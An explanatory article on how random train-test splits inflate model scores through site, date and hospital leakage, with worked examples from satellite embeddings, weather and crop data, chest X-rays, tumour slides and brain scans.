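Since 2025, many researchers have replaced hand-picked environmental features with ready-made embeddings from large models of satellite data. AlphaEarth provides 64 numbers for each ten-metre square of land and each year, and Tessera provides 128. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) explains how both models work. Tessera compresses one year of optical and radar readings from a single square. AlphaEarth also uses the surrounding squares, and it was trained so that a decoder could reconstruct elevation and climate, among other things, from its embeddings. Both models' published embeddings are computed from satellite images alone, without coordinates.

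Such embeddings can identify a site even if they contain no information about where it is. AlphaEarth stores each embedding as 64 numbers of 8 bits, or 512 bits in total, while 9 bits are enough to distinguish 500 stations. Many of the 512 bits are redundant, but far more remain than are needed. All records from one station in one year receive the same embedding, so it acts as 64 static covariates. It also restores covariates that a researcher may have deleted on purpose. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis across the United States recovered temperature and elevation from the embeddings with an R² of about 0.97.

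If the embeddings also encode position, a model can use them to predict a site's offset from those of its neighbours. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, tested for this on 284 European solar farms, which look much alike everywhere. They trained models to predict each farm's coordinates from its embedding, keeping farms within 25 km of each other on the same side of the train-test split. With a simple linear method, the average error was 180 km for AlphaEarth and 236 to 257 km for two versions of Tessera. The raw colours of the satellite image gave errors of 381 to 392 km, and random guessing gave 1,350 km.

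Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because 81% of the farms are in Spain and a constant guess in the middle of the country would do much better. As a stronger check, the study shuffled the locations of the blocks of farms 999 times and refitted the linear model each time. The real locations always gave a smaller error than the shuffled ones. The embeddings therefore contain information about position, though the paper does not claim that they encode coordinates explicitly. Climate, soil and vegetation vary gradually across Europe, so a faithful description of the land will always contain some hint of where it is. Training a model to predict location from the inputs is also a general test for leakage, which a later section covers.

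Models trained on embeddings can also fail when applied far from where they were trained. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (Goyal, Sar and colleagues, 2026) trained models to recognise crops in the United States and in India. On American counties left out of training, models using AlphaEarth embeddings scored 0.82, while those using simple measures of greenness and its seasonal cycle scored 0.37 to 0.45. When applied to the other continent without local labels, the embedding models kept only 16 to 28% of their accuracy, and the models using simple measures kept 60 to 93%.

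This fits the idea that the embeddings describe a crop partly through the region it grows in, but the evidence is indirect. The Indian crop was sown in late 2020, but the embedding covered calendar year 2021, so it missed the first half of the season. Each Indian embedding also averaged an area about ten times the size of a typical field there.

An embedding can also contain position because coordinates were among its inputs. In *Urban functional knowledge transfer through global representations amid uneven data*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced a new embedding for cities by combining AlphaEarth with descriptions of shops, schools and other places, and with each cell's coordinates, converted into 81 numbers. Someone who downloads the embedding sees no coordinate column. They trained versions on 15 countries and applied each to 15 cities. Removing the coordinates hardly changed which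 countries' versions worked in which cities (a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of results). Either position mattered little for this task, or the AlphaEarth numbers already contained the positional information the model needed.

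## How large has the inflation been in environmental data?

Researchers measure the inflation by scoring the same model on the same data with a random split and with a grouped split. The split gap is the first score minus the second. In environmental studies, this gap has ranged from almost nothing to more than 1 in R². The group that leaks can be a station, a county or a country, but also a storm or a single day that many stations recorded.

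Leakage rarely explains the whole gap, because the left-out places or dates may be harder to predict and the model also trains on different records.

### Antarctic temperature and soil water

The early demonstration is the 2018 work of Meyer and colleagues. Besides Antarctic air temperature, they modelled the water content of the soil at a research farm in the United States. They compared a random split with a split that left out whole locations, and then repeated the second test after choosing the model's variables more carefully. The R² values were:

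| | Random split | Left-out locations | Left-out locations, after variable selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic air temperature | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Soil water on the farm | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The split gap was 0.66 for temperature and 0.43 for soil water. Even on a single farm, where the sensors have similar weather, the model's R² fell by nearly half at locations outside the training data.

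Meyer and colleagues attributed the gap to misleading variables that let the model fit individual locations, much as latitude and longitude did in the later land-cover study. Their selection procedure starts with a few variables and adds another only if it improves predictions at left-out locations. Removing variables helped, so at least part of the gap came from how the model used its inputs, not just from those locations being harder to predict. Hanna Meyer's tutorial for CAST, which uses soil-moisture sensors on a farm, also traces the overfitting to particular variables.

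The selection recovered about a third of the temperature gap and a seventh of the soil-water gap. The rest could come from local offsets that no available variable explains, or from places unlike any in the training data, and the scores aren't enough to distinguish the two. The recovered share may be slightly too high if the same locations were used for both the selection and the final score.

### Power outages on the US East Coast

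*Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, published in August 2026, compares three splits, two labels and three sets of inputs on the same data. The data cover daily outages by county in 13 East Coast states from 2018 to 2023. Most counties have no serious outage on most days, so the researchers kept only the 28 dates on which at least 40 counties had unusually many customers without power. Six of these dates were hurricanes and eight were winter storms.

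They trained XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, on three sets of inputs. The first was ten weather variables, such as wind gusts, rainfall and soil moisture. The second added tree density near built-up land, a static covariate. The third was 2,560 numbers per county and day from Prithvi WxC, a weather model from NASA and IBM. The label was either the number or the share of customers without power.

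The random split put 80% of the records in the training set and 20% in the test set, and the researchers repeated it 20 times. They then left out each state in turn, and then each date in turn. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors, so lower is better. An error of 0.060 in the share is six percentage points.

| Label | Inputs | Random split | Left-out state | Left-out date |
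|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Weather | 1,807 | 2,186 | 2,766 |
| Customers | Weather and tree density | 1,796 | 2,235 | 2,675 |
| Customers | Prithvi WxC | 1,720 | 2,530 | 3,347 |
| Share | Weather | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.078 |
| Share | Weather and tree density | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.076 |
| Share | Prithvi WxC | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.088 |

With weather inputs, leaving out a state raised the error by 21% for the number of customers but only about 2% for the share.

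The likely reason is the county offset, which is large in a raw count and much smaller in the share. Suppose one county has 30,000 customers and another has 500,000, and a storm cuts off 10% of the customers in each. The share is 0.10 in both, but the counts are 3,000 and 50,000. Doubling the damage in the small county adds only 3,000 to its count, so a model that minimises error in the customer count gains more from identifying the county than from learning the effect of strong winds.

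The researchers inferred from the scores that static covariates identify the county, but did not test this directly. The differences they rely on are small. Under the random split, adding tree density lowered the error by 11 customers, but the 95% confidence interval around each error is about 48 customers either way. R² for the count rose from 0.32 to 0.36, again with overlapping intervals. In left-out states, tree density raised the error by about 50 customers, which is consistent with their explanation, but the paper gives no interval for that comparison.

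The Prithvi WxC results fit the explanation better. These inputs gave the lowest error for the count under the random split but the highest in left-out states, where the error rose by 810 customers, more than twice the rise with weather inputs. The random split made the wrong inputs look best, as it did with the wrong network in the ship recordings. Prithvi WxC was trained on static features such as land cover, so its output could help to identify a county. However, 2,560 inputs also give a model more ways to overfit, which the researchers suggest as a reason for its poor results on new storms.

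Leaving out a date raised the error most, by 53% for the count and 30% for the share with weather inputs. Every county still had training records from other dates, so missing county information can't explain this. Under the random split, about 80% of the counties that a hurricane reached were in the training data. The model could learn how destructive that storm had been and apply this to the remaining counties. Storms also differ, so a new one would be harder to predict even without a leak. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

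Two details of the comparison make the table harder to interpret. The errors for left-out states are averages over 13 tests, which gives Delaware's three counties the same weight as Florida's 67. The researchers also compared each model with a null model that always guesses the average of the test records. No forecaster could use this null model because it requires the answers, so the models' failure to meaningfully beat it on the number of customers in a new storm is less damaging than it first appears. On the share of customers, the models beat it consistently only for hurricanes.

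### Rainfall and the shared date

Daily rainfall forecasting is a clearer example of how a date can leak. *RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used 618,650 daily records from 35 stations in Bangladesh, covering 1948 to 2014, to forecast whether at least 1 mm of rain would fall the next day. Some of the models received only the station number and the date. These inputs contain no information about the current weather, so such a model can legitimately learn only how often it rains at each station at each time of year. Meteorologists call a forecast based on such long-term averages climatology, and use it as the baseline a useful model has to beat.

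Alve and colleagues tested the models in three ways. The first was a random split. The second trained on the years up to 1999 and tested on 2005 onwards. The third did the same but also left out the test stations, a fifth of the stations at a time. The AUC values for a random forest and for climatology were:

| Forecast | Random split | Later years | Later years at left-out stations |
|---|---|---|---|
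| Station and date only | 0.889 | 0.835 | 0.832 |
| Recent rainfall added | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| Climatology | 0.847 | 0.859 | 0.854 |

The model that received only the station and date scored higher under the random split than any of Alve and colleagues' models did on later years, including those that received a week of recent rainfall. On later years, the station-and-date model scored below climatology.

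The random split let the model infer a day's weather at one station from other stations' records for the same day. Suppose it has to predict rain at one station on 12 July 1987, when all 35 stations reported. The training data include that day's records from about 27 of the other 34 stations. A decision tree can split on year, month and day until it isolates the date, and its prediction is then the share of those stations where it rained. This is a good guess because rain usually covers many stations at once. The median correlation between two stations in whether it rained on a given day was 0.51.

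As a check, Alve and colleagues deliberately leaked same-day information to another tree-based model. They tested it on later years and added one input, the average rainfall at all other stations on the day to be forecast, which raised AUC from 0.849 to 0.921. With only the station and date as inputs, the same model scored 0.867 under the random split, so the split gave it part of the advantage of knowing that day's rainfall elsewhere.

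Climatology scored slightly higher on the later years than under the random split, so those years were not harder to predict in general. Part of the drop, however, occurs because the test years lie beyond the range of the training years, where decision trees extrapolate poorly. When the station number and the year were removed from a model with recent rainfall, its forecasts for later years removed 9.1% of climatology's squared error instead of 7.4%. These inputs can therefore make forecasts worse even when the split is sound.

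Monthly totals showed the same leakage. Under the random split, a random forest given only the station and date had an average error of 77.3 mm, against 83.9 mm for climatology. On later years, the forest did worse than climatology, with errors of 87.1 mm and 80.3 mm.

These results matter for any test that groups records by station alone. If a researcher holds out one station but trains on other stations' records from the same days, a model that has the date among its inputs can still learn the weather on those days. This leak requires only shared dates and weather that extends over several stations. Alve and colleagues did not run this split, so the size of the leak in their data is unknown. In their results, leaving out the stations as well as the years lowered the AUC of the station-and-date model by only 0.003, so the date accounted for far more of the drop than the station did. Holding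 out locations and dates together prevents this leak, and Meyer and colleagues included such a split in 2018.

Readings from neighbouring stations are a leak only if they would be unavailable when the model is used. A forecaster predicting tomorrow's rain already knows how much has fallen at the other stations. Adding those readings increased the model's reduction in squared error relative to climatology from 9.1% to 13.1%. If the task is to fill gaps in old records, even the neighbours' readings for the missing day are legitimate inputs.

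### Crop yields by year and by country

A year shared by training and test data can leak information in the same way as a shared day. In *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026) diagnosed the error in their own first results. XGBoost predicted wheat and maize yields with an R² of 0.994 under a random split, but −0.20 when they held out whole years for testing.

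Most of that gap of 1.20 came from duplicated rows. The table had 414 rows but only 46 observations, one for each of two crops in 23 years. One source file listed nine temperature readings for each year, so merging it with the yields repeated each yield nine times. After Asif and colleagues removed the copies, R² was 0.54 under the random split and 0.24 with whole years left out.

Shared years probably explain some of the remaining gap of 0.30. The inputs did not include the year, but they included a national pesticide-use figure that was the same for both crops. This figure fell by exactly 989.2 tonnes every year between 2001 and 2013, which makes it a proxy identifier for the year. With only 46 observations, the gap is uncertain and depends on the model. It was 0.15 for a random forest and almost zero for support vector regression, which scored 0.38 and 0.37 on the two tests.

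The same researchers found almost no gap in a second dataset of wheat yields in 36 districts of Punjab over 13 seasons. These models received only the district and the season. XGBoost's typical error was 0.240 tonnes per hectare under a random split and 0.258 when whole seasons were absent from training. Predicting each district's average yield gave errors of 0.263 and 0.261. Seasons accounted for only 6.7% of the variance in yield, so information about the season improved predictions little.

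Districts, by contrast, accounted for 85.4% of the variance, and every district was in the training data in both tests. The small gap therefore supports only a claim about performance in these 36 districts.

Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, tested a new-site claim, with countries as the sites, on 6,404 maize yield records from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. Adjei trained nine models by pairing each of three sets of inputs with each of three learning methods. All three sets used satellite images, and one also used rainfall. The models' R² values were between 0.17 and 0.30 under a random split, but between −0.09 and −0.03 when Adjei left out each country in turn.

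Average yields ranged from 1,256 kg per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda, so recognising the country helps a model predict yield. Based on the published averages, a site-only baseline, which predicts each country's average, would have an R² of about 0.27 under a random split. The best of the nine models reached 0.30, which is little evidence that the models learned more than to recognise countries. It doesn't prove that they learned only that, because they could have reached similar scores in other ways, and Adjei trained them on the logarithm of yield, which tends to lower R² calculated in kilograms.

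The models learned something that applied across borders. Predicting the average yield of the other countries for a left-out country gives an overall R² of about −0.14, by the same kind of calculation. The best model scored −0.03, so its squared error was about a tenth lower, but this was too little to make up for lacking information about the new country's usual yield.

Differences in data collection could also contribute to the gap, since the Nigerian yields came from regional statistics and the other countries' yields came from individual farms. Even without Nigeria, the models with satellite bands and rainfall still had R² between −0.28 and −0.14 on the other four countries. Scores across the five test countries also varied far more between countries than between sets of inputs, so the study can't rank the inputs. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*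 (2026) recounts a dispute over whether leaving out a whole region is too hard a test for some uses.

### Borehole temperatures

The gap was modest in a study of underground temperatures. *In-context learning enables continental-scale subsurface temperature prediction from sparse local observations* (O'Malley, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to predict the temperature at a given place and depth from readings in nearby boreholes. On combined data from the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, the average error was 3.9 °C under a random split, 4.2 °C when all readings from a borehole stayed on the same side of the split, and 4.9 °C when all readings from a one-degree block of latitude and longitude stayed on the same side.

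The small difference between the first two figures is to be expected, because more than 95% of the wells in the American part of the data had a single reading, so a random split rarely put readings from the same well on both sides. The model also had less to memorise, because O'Malley and colleagues shifted and rotated the coordinates of each group of boreholes during training. The network therefore learned from the boreholes' relative positions and could not store a map of temperatures by latitude and longitude.

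The block test also gave the model more information than a test on a new site usually does. For each prediction, the network received 20 readings from other boreholes, which in the block test came from the held-out data. These readings directly indicate the local temperature level, whereas the models of Antarctic temperature and African maize had no comparable information at a new site. The 4.9 °C error therefore applies to a new area where someone has already drilled and measured. In the main test on American data, reducing the nearby readings from 20 to one raised the average error from 4.75 to 6.15 °C, and the error would probably be higher still in an area without boreholes.

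## How large has the inflation been in medical data?

In medical data the site is usually a hospital, and its offset is the prevalence of the disease among its patients. Prevalence varies widely because hospitals treat different kinds of patients. Their images also differ for reasons unrelated to disease, such as the make of the scanner, so a network can often identify the hospital from the image alone.

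### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the founding case. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

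They trained a standard image-recognition network on Mount Sinai data, on NIH data, or on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. At Mount Sinai and the NIH, all images of one patient stayed on the same side of the split, so the network could not gain by recognising a patient. The AUC values were:

| Training data | Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
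| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems combined and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The AUC on a mixture can exceed the AUC on each of its parts because AUC compares pairs of patients, and most pairs in this mixture come from two different hospitals.

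Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system from the image. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but cropping it out would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

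Departments within a hospital were just as easy to recognise. A network that had to tell whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai were taken on the wards or in the emergency department correctly classified all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model trained and tested at a single hospital can also score higher by recognising which department an image came from.

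### The AUC of a site-only baseline

A site-only baseline scores each patient by their hospital's prevalence in the training data. With two hospitals, A and B, where A has the higher prevalence, the baseline's AUC depends only on p, the share of all positive cases that come from A, and q, the share of all negative cases that come from A.

Now draw one positive and one negative case at random. With probability p(1 − q), the positive case comes from A and the negative one from B, and the baseline ranks them correctly. With probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), both come from the same hospital, so they tie, and AUC counts a tie as half. In the remaining pairs the baseline is wrong. Adding these up gives

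AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½(1 + p − q)

If the two hospitals have the same prevalence, p equals q and the baseline scores 0.5. If all positive cases come from one hospital and all negative cases from the other, it scores 1.

In the pneumonia data, 14,515 of 42,396 Mount Sinai images and 1,353 of 112,120 NIH images were positive. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91.5% of the positive images (14,515 of 15,868) and 20.1% of the negative images (27,881 of 138,648). The formula gives ½(1 + 0.915 − 0.201) = 0.857. Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for this baseline on the test set alone, where the shares differ slightly.

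A predictor that uses no X-rays thus reaches an AUC of 0.861 on the test where the network reached 0.931. The 0.861 is higher than any network's AUC within a single hospital system.

By the same counts, about 73% of the pairs have a positive case from Mount Sinai and a negative one from the NIH, about 2% are the reverse, and the other 25% lie within one hospital system. The network scored 0.805 and 0.733 within the two systems, so to reach 0.931 overall it must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different systems correctly. It ranked about 79% of the pairs within a system correctly, and only those comparisons are useful to a radiologist at one hospital.

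The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is a less exact measure of the inflation. Indiana had only 39 positive images, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The hospitals also differed in ways other than prevalence. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana images came from outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Differences like these probably explain why the networks trained on one system scored 0.055 and 0.085 lower when tested on the other, since a network trained on a single system can't learn to use differences between systems to predict pneumonia.

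Pooling the data didn't harm the model in Indiana, where the network trained on both systems scored highest of the three, although the intervals overlap. The mistake is to read 0.931 as a measure of how well the network detects pneumonia.

### Changing only the prevalence

To separate prevalence from the other differences, Zech and colleagues built five new datasets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In each, 5% of the patients had pneumonia overall, but the researchers sampled the patients so that the cases were spread differently between the two systems. They then trained a network on each dataset. The table adds the AUC of a site-only baseline, calculated from the formula above:

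| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | Site-only baseline | Network, Mount Sinai and NIH | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal, the network scored almost the same on the familiar systems as in Indiana. The hospital was as easy to recognise as before, but recognising it no longer helped predict pneumonia. As the difference in prevalence grew, the score on the familiar systems rose by up to 0.16 and the score in Indiana fell by up to 0.09.

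The rise is well beyond chance. The fall in Indiana is less certain because each of those scores has an interval of about ±0.09, but all four unequal datasets gave a lower score than the balanced one. This suggests that the networks learned less about pneumonia when the hospital already predicted much of the label. The ship number had a similar effect in the sound recordings, where it displaced features that also applied to new ships.

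### When each diagnosis has its own source

The formula's extreme case, with p = 1 and q = 0, arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers had few X-rays of infected patients, so they often combined a new collection of COVID-19 images with older collections of other patients. A model could then make the diagnosis just by recognising which collection an image came from.

In one experiment in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) trained a network on COVID-19 images that all came from a German hospital and images of other pneumonias that all came from the NIH. The network's AUC was 1.00 on further images from these two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUC below 0.5 means that the network tended to rank the patients in the wrong order. The researchers had cropped every image to the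 area around the lungs to remove dates, letters and arrows, so these markings are unlikely to explain the result.

In a second experiment, both kinds of image came from the regional health system of Valencia, Spain, and the same team had prepared both collections. The AUC was 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on unfamiliar ones. The AUC on unfamiliar sources had been 0.38 in the first experiment, but the two experiments tested on different images, so the rise is only a rough sign that the shared source helped. A large gap remained, perhaps because the pneumonia images were taken before the pandemic and the equipment or its settings had since changed.

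### Tumour slides

Many models that read scanned slides of stained tissue, which pathologists use to diagnose cancer, were trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive to which many hospitals sent samples. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) measured how well a network can tell which hospital submitted a slide, using more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The AUC for identifying the hospital was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given clinical information instead, such as age, ancestry and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the result.

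A simulation by Howard and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used slides from a single contributor, the University of Pittsburgh, to keep real differences in processing small. They picked 23 of 69 slides as targets and trained a network to tell them from the rest, as if the targets had come from another hospital. They varied both the share of targets whose tumours lacked the oestrogen receptor, a biological difference that changes how the tissue looks, and the share whose staining they artificially changed, which ranged from none to all.

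The network found the targets more easily as more of them lacked the receptor, but this no longer held once the staining change was common. When every target had the staining change, the AUC was 1.00, and it stayed at 0.934 or above with standard colour-correction methods. Site prediction on the real slides had a similarly high AUC, which also fell only modestly after colour correction. Howard and colleagues concluded that the network recognises hospitals mainly by how they prepare slides. The simulation does not prove this, because it did not vary scanner or image compression, which also differ between slides.

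They then measured the inflation by training networks to predict 58 outcomes, such as mutations, ancestry and survival. They used three-fold cross-validation, once with each hospital's slides spread across the folds and once with each hospital confined to one fold. AUC was 0.069 lower on average when hospitals were separate, with changes ranging from a rise of 0.042 to a fall of 0.291. Of the 56 outcomes that the networks could predict when hospitals were shared, 51 had a lower AUC when hospitals were separate, and the networks could no longer predict 20.

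The average hides large differences between outcomes:

| Outcome and cancer type | AUC, hospitals shared | AUC, hospitals separate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation, colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK gene fusion, squamous lung | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
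| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Ancestry is a typical case of a large offset because hospitals serve different populations. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides whose patients were mostly of African ancestry. Networks trained on other Chicago slides were more likely than networks trained without any Chicago slides to label tissue from Chicago's patients of European ancestry as coming from patients of African ancestry. The test included only three such patients, so it only illustrates the effect.

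Performance fell much less for features that a pathologist can see under the microscope. It fell little or not at all for tumour grade, the two main types of breast cancer and hormone receptors. The same was true of several common mutations, including TP53 in three cancer types. BRAF mutations in colon cancer remained detectable in this study when hospitals were separate, and earlier TCGA models for them had also worked on outside data.

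Only part of the 0.069 is inflation. Some mutations were rare, so chance could change their scores considerably. In colorectal cancer, few hospitals contributed, and keeping each hospital in a single fold left seven outcomes unevenly spread across the folds. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that this test also hides any real link between tissue and outcome that exists at only one hospital.

### Whether foundation models still encode the hospital

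Since about 2023, most work on tumour slides has started from foundation models, which are large networks trained on many unlabelled images. Researchers reuse their embeddings as inputs to smaller models for particular tasks. Because the training data span many hospitals and contain no diagnoses, one might hope that the embeddings do not encode which hospital a slide came from.

*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024), one of the first tests, reports that simple linear methods could recover the submitting hospital from the embeddings of every model tested, most accurately for the models with the best published results. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) reports that embeddings from three leading models, UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow, also predicted the institution well.

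de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared the hospital signal with the biological one. They used 2,000 small image patches of five cancer types from five centres. From the embeddings of ten foundation models, a simple classifier identified the centre with an accuracy of 93 to 99%, and the cancer type with an accuracy of 69 to 83%. The test used ten patches from each slide and ordinary five-fold cross-validation. If patches from one slide fell in different folds, some of the accuracy on both tasks could come from recognising the slide.

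Their second measure, the robustness index, does not require a classifier. For each patch, it finds the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. The index is the total number of these neighbours with the same cancer type as the original patch, divided by the total number from the same centre. A value above 1 means that similarity depends more on the cancer than on the centre. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, although it predicted cancer type more accurately than any other model.

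The hospital signal also caused errors. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours that contributed to mistakes. If the hospital did not matter, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the same hospital as the patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

Newer models have improved, but the hospital signature remains. In June 2026, a team from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, the company Aignostics and other institutions published PathoROB, a benchmark of about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD reports that a patch's hospital could be predicted from the embeddings of 20 widely used models with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

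PathoROB uses a revised robustness index that cannot exceed 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, cites an earlier report that 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on this index, and that models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Robustness seems to be a fairly stable property of each model. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models by a different measure on three benchmarks, and the rankings agreed closely (correlation about 0.90). Further training can raise the robustness index, which rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on average across ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

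Recent models did better in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. The embeddings of UNI-v2 and TITAN depended more on biology than on staining or scanner. TITAN, which summarises a whole slide instead of small patches, was less affected. But the best models still lost 6 to 10% in accuracy on slides that several institutions had stained.

These results show that a model can identify the hospital from the embeddings, but this inflates a score only when the outcome also differs between hospitals, as in Zech and colleagues' unequal datasets. Outcomes often differ between hospitals in TCGA; Howard and colleagues found, for example, that tumour stage varied by hospital in all six cancer types.

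The evidence for X-ray foundation models is thinner. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) trained a network to tell four large public X-ray collections apart, which it did almost perfectly. All the images were taken from back to front, so differences in viewing angle cannot explain the result. The images therefore still contain information about their source, but the network was trained to find it, so the result does not establish what a foundation model retains.

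*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It measured how closely 153 pairs of models agreed on each of 2,500 chest X-rays. The image's source dataset accounted for 48% of the variation in agreement, the angle of view for 36%, the patient's sex and age for 15%, and the medical findings for 10%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they overlap, and part of the dataset's share may reflect the angle of view or the patients.

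Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) came closest to a direct test in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*. They studied models that learn from X-rays together with the written reports, and could predict from the models' embeddings which folder of a public collection an image had come from. The collection does not record the hospital, and they stress that the folders are only a proxy for the source, so their result does not prove that the models identify hospitals.

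### Brain scans for ADHD

Holding out whole sites does not always lower the score. Rao, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion...*, trained a network to recognise attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using brain scans from seven sites, covering 280 people with ADHD and 488 without it. Under five-fold cross-validation that mixed the sites, accuracy was 74.8%. When they left out each site in turn, accuracy averaged 76.5% over the five sites that had scanned both groups.

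These two averages cover different people, because the other two sites had scanned only people without ADHD. When every person is counted once, accuracy with whole sites held out was 75.8%, one percentage point higher than with the mixed split. With 768 people, each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.6 points due to chance, so the difference is indistinguishable from zero.

The result is good evidence that recognising the site did not raise this model's score by much. Two sites had no ADHD patients, so a network that relied on the site could have classified everyone there correctly under the mixed split, but it would have lost that advantage when those sites were left out.

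In the mixed split, Rao and colleagues kept the version of the network that scored highest on the test fold during training, which weakens the comparison. Accuracy on that fold could change by five points from one pass through the data to the next, so this choice raises the score for reasons unrelated to location. Most of the held-out sites are smaller than a fold and so give noisier scores. If Rao and colleagues chose the version in the same way for those sites, the selection could have hidden a small drop.

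The equal score also does not show that the network detects ADHD, because a test on new sites cannot expose a shortcut that works at every site. In a check of 577 participants, 79% of those with the most common form of ADHD in the data were male, compared with 47% of those without ADHD. The formula for the site-only baseline applies to any yes-or-no variable, so sex alone would give an AUC of ½(1 + 0.794 − 0.472) = 0.66 among these participants. People with ADHD were also about a year younger on average. Rao and colleagues did not correct for either difference, and a network that can infer sex or age from a brain scan would keep that advantage at a new site.

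The gap may also be small because Rao and colleagues used brain maps that had already been aligned to a common template and partly rescaled, which probably removed some differences between scanners. The same team's earlier model, VoxSTNet, used nearly raw scans from the same project and scored 98.7% under a mixed split and 78.4% with whole sites held out. Recognising the site is unlikely to explain the whole 20-point gap, because most sites scanned people both with and without ADHD. Some other link between the training and test records, such as several samples from one person, may have contributed. The two models perform about equally well at new sites, but VoxSTNet scores 24 points higher under the mixed split.

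## Do public benchmarks and AI agents make the same mistake?

A public benchmark usually comes with a fixed split into training and test data, so that teams can compare their scores. If the split puts records from one group on both sides, every paper that uses the benchmark has the same leak, as with VTUAD, the ship-sound dataset. Later users have little reason to change the split, because their scores would no longer be comparable with earlier ones. AI agents that build models have the same problem when someone gives them a leaky test set, and they can also create it when they choose the split themselves.

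### Splits that come with the data

In the simplest cases, the training data contain copies of test records. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) shows that images from the validation and test sets of the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, an aerial-image benchmark, also appear in its training data.

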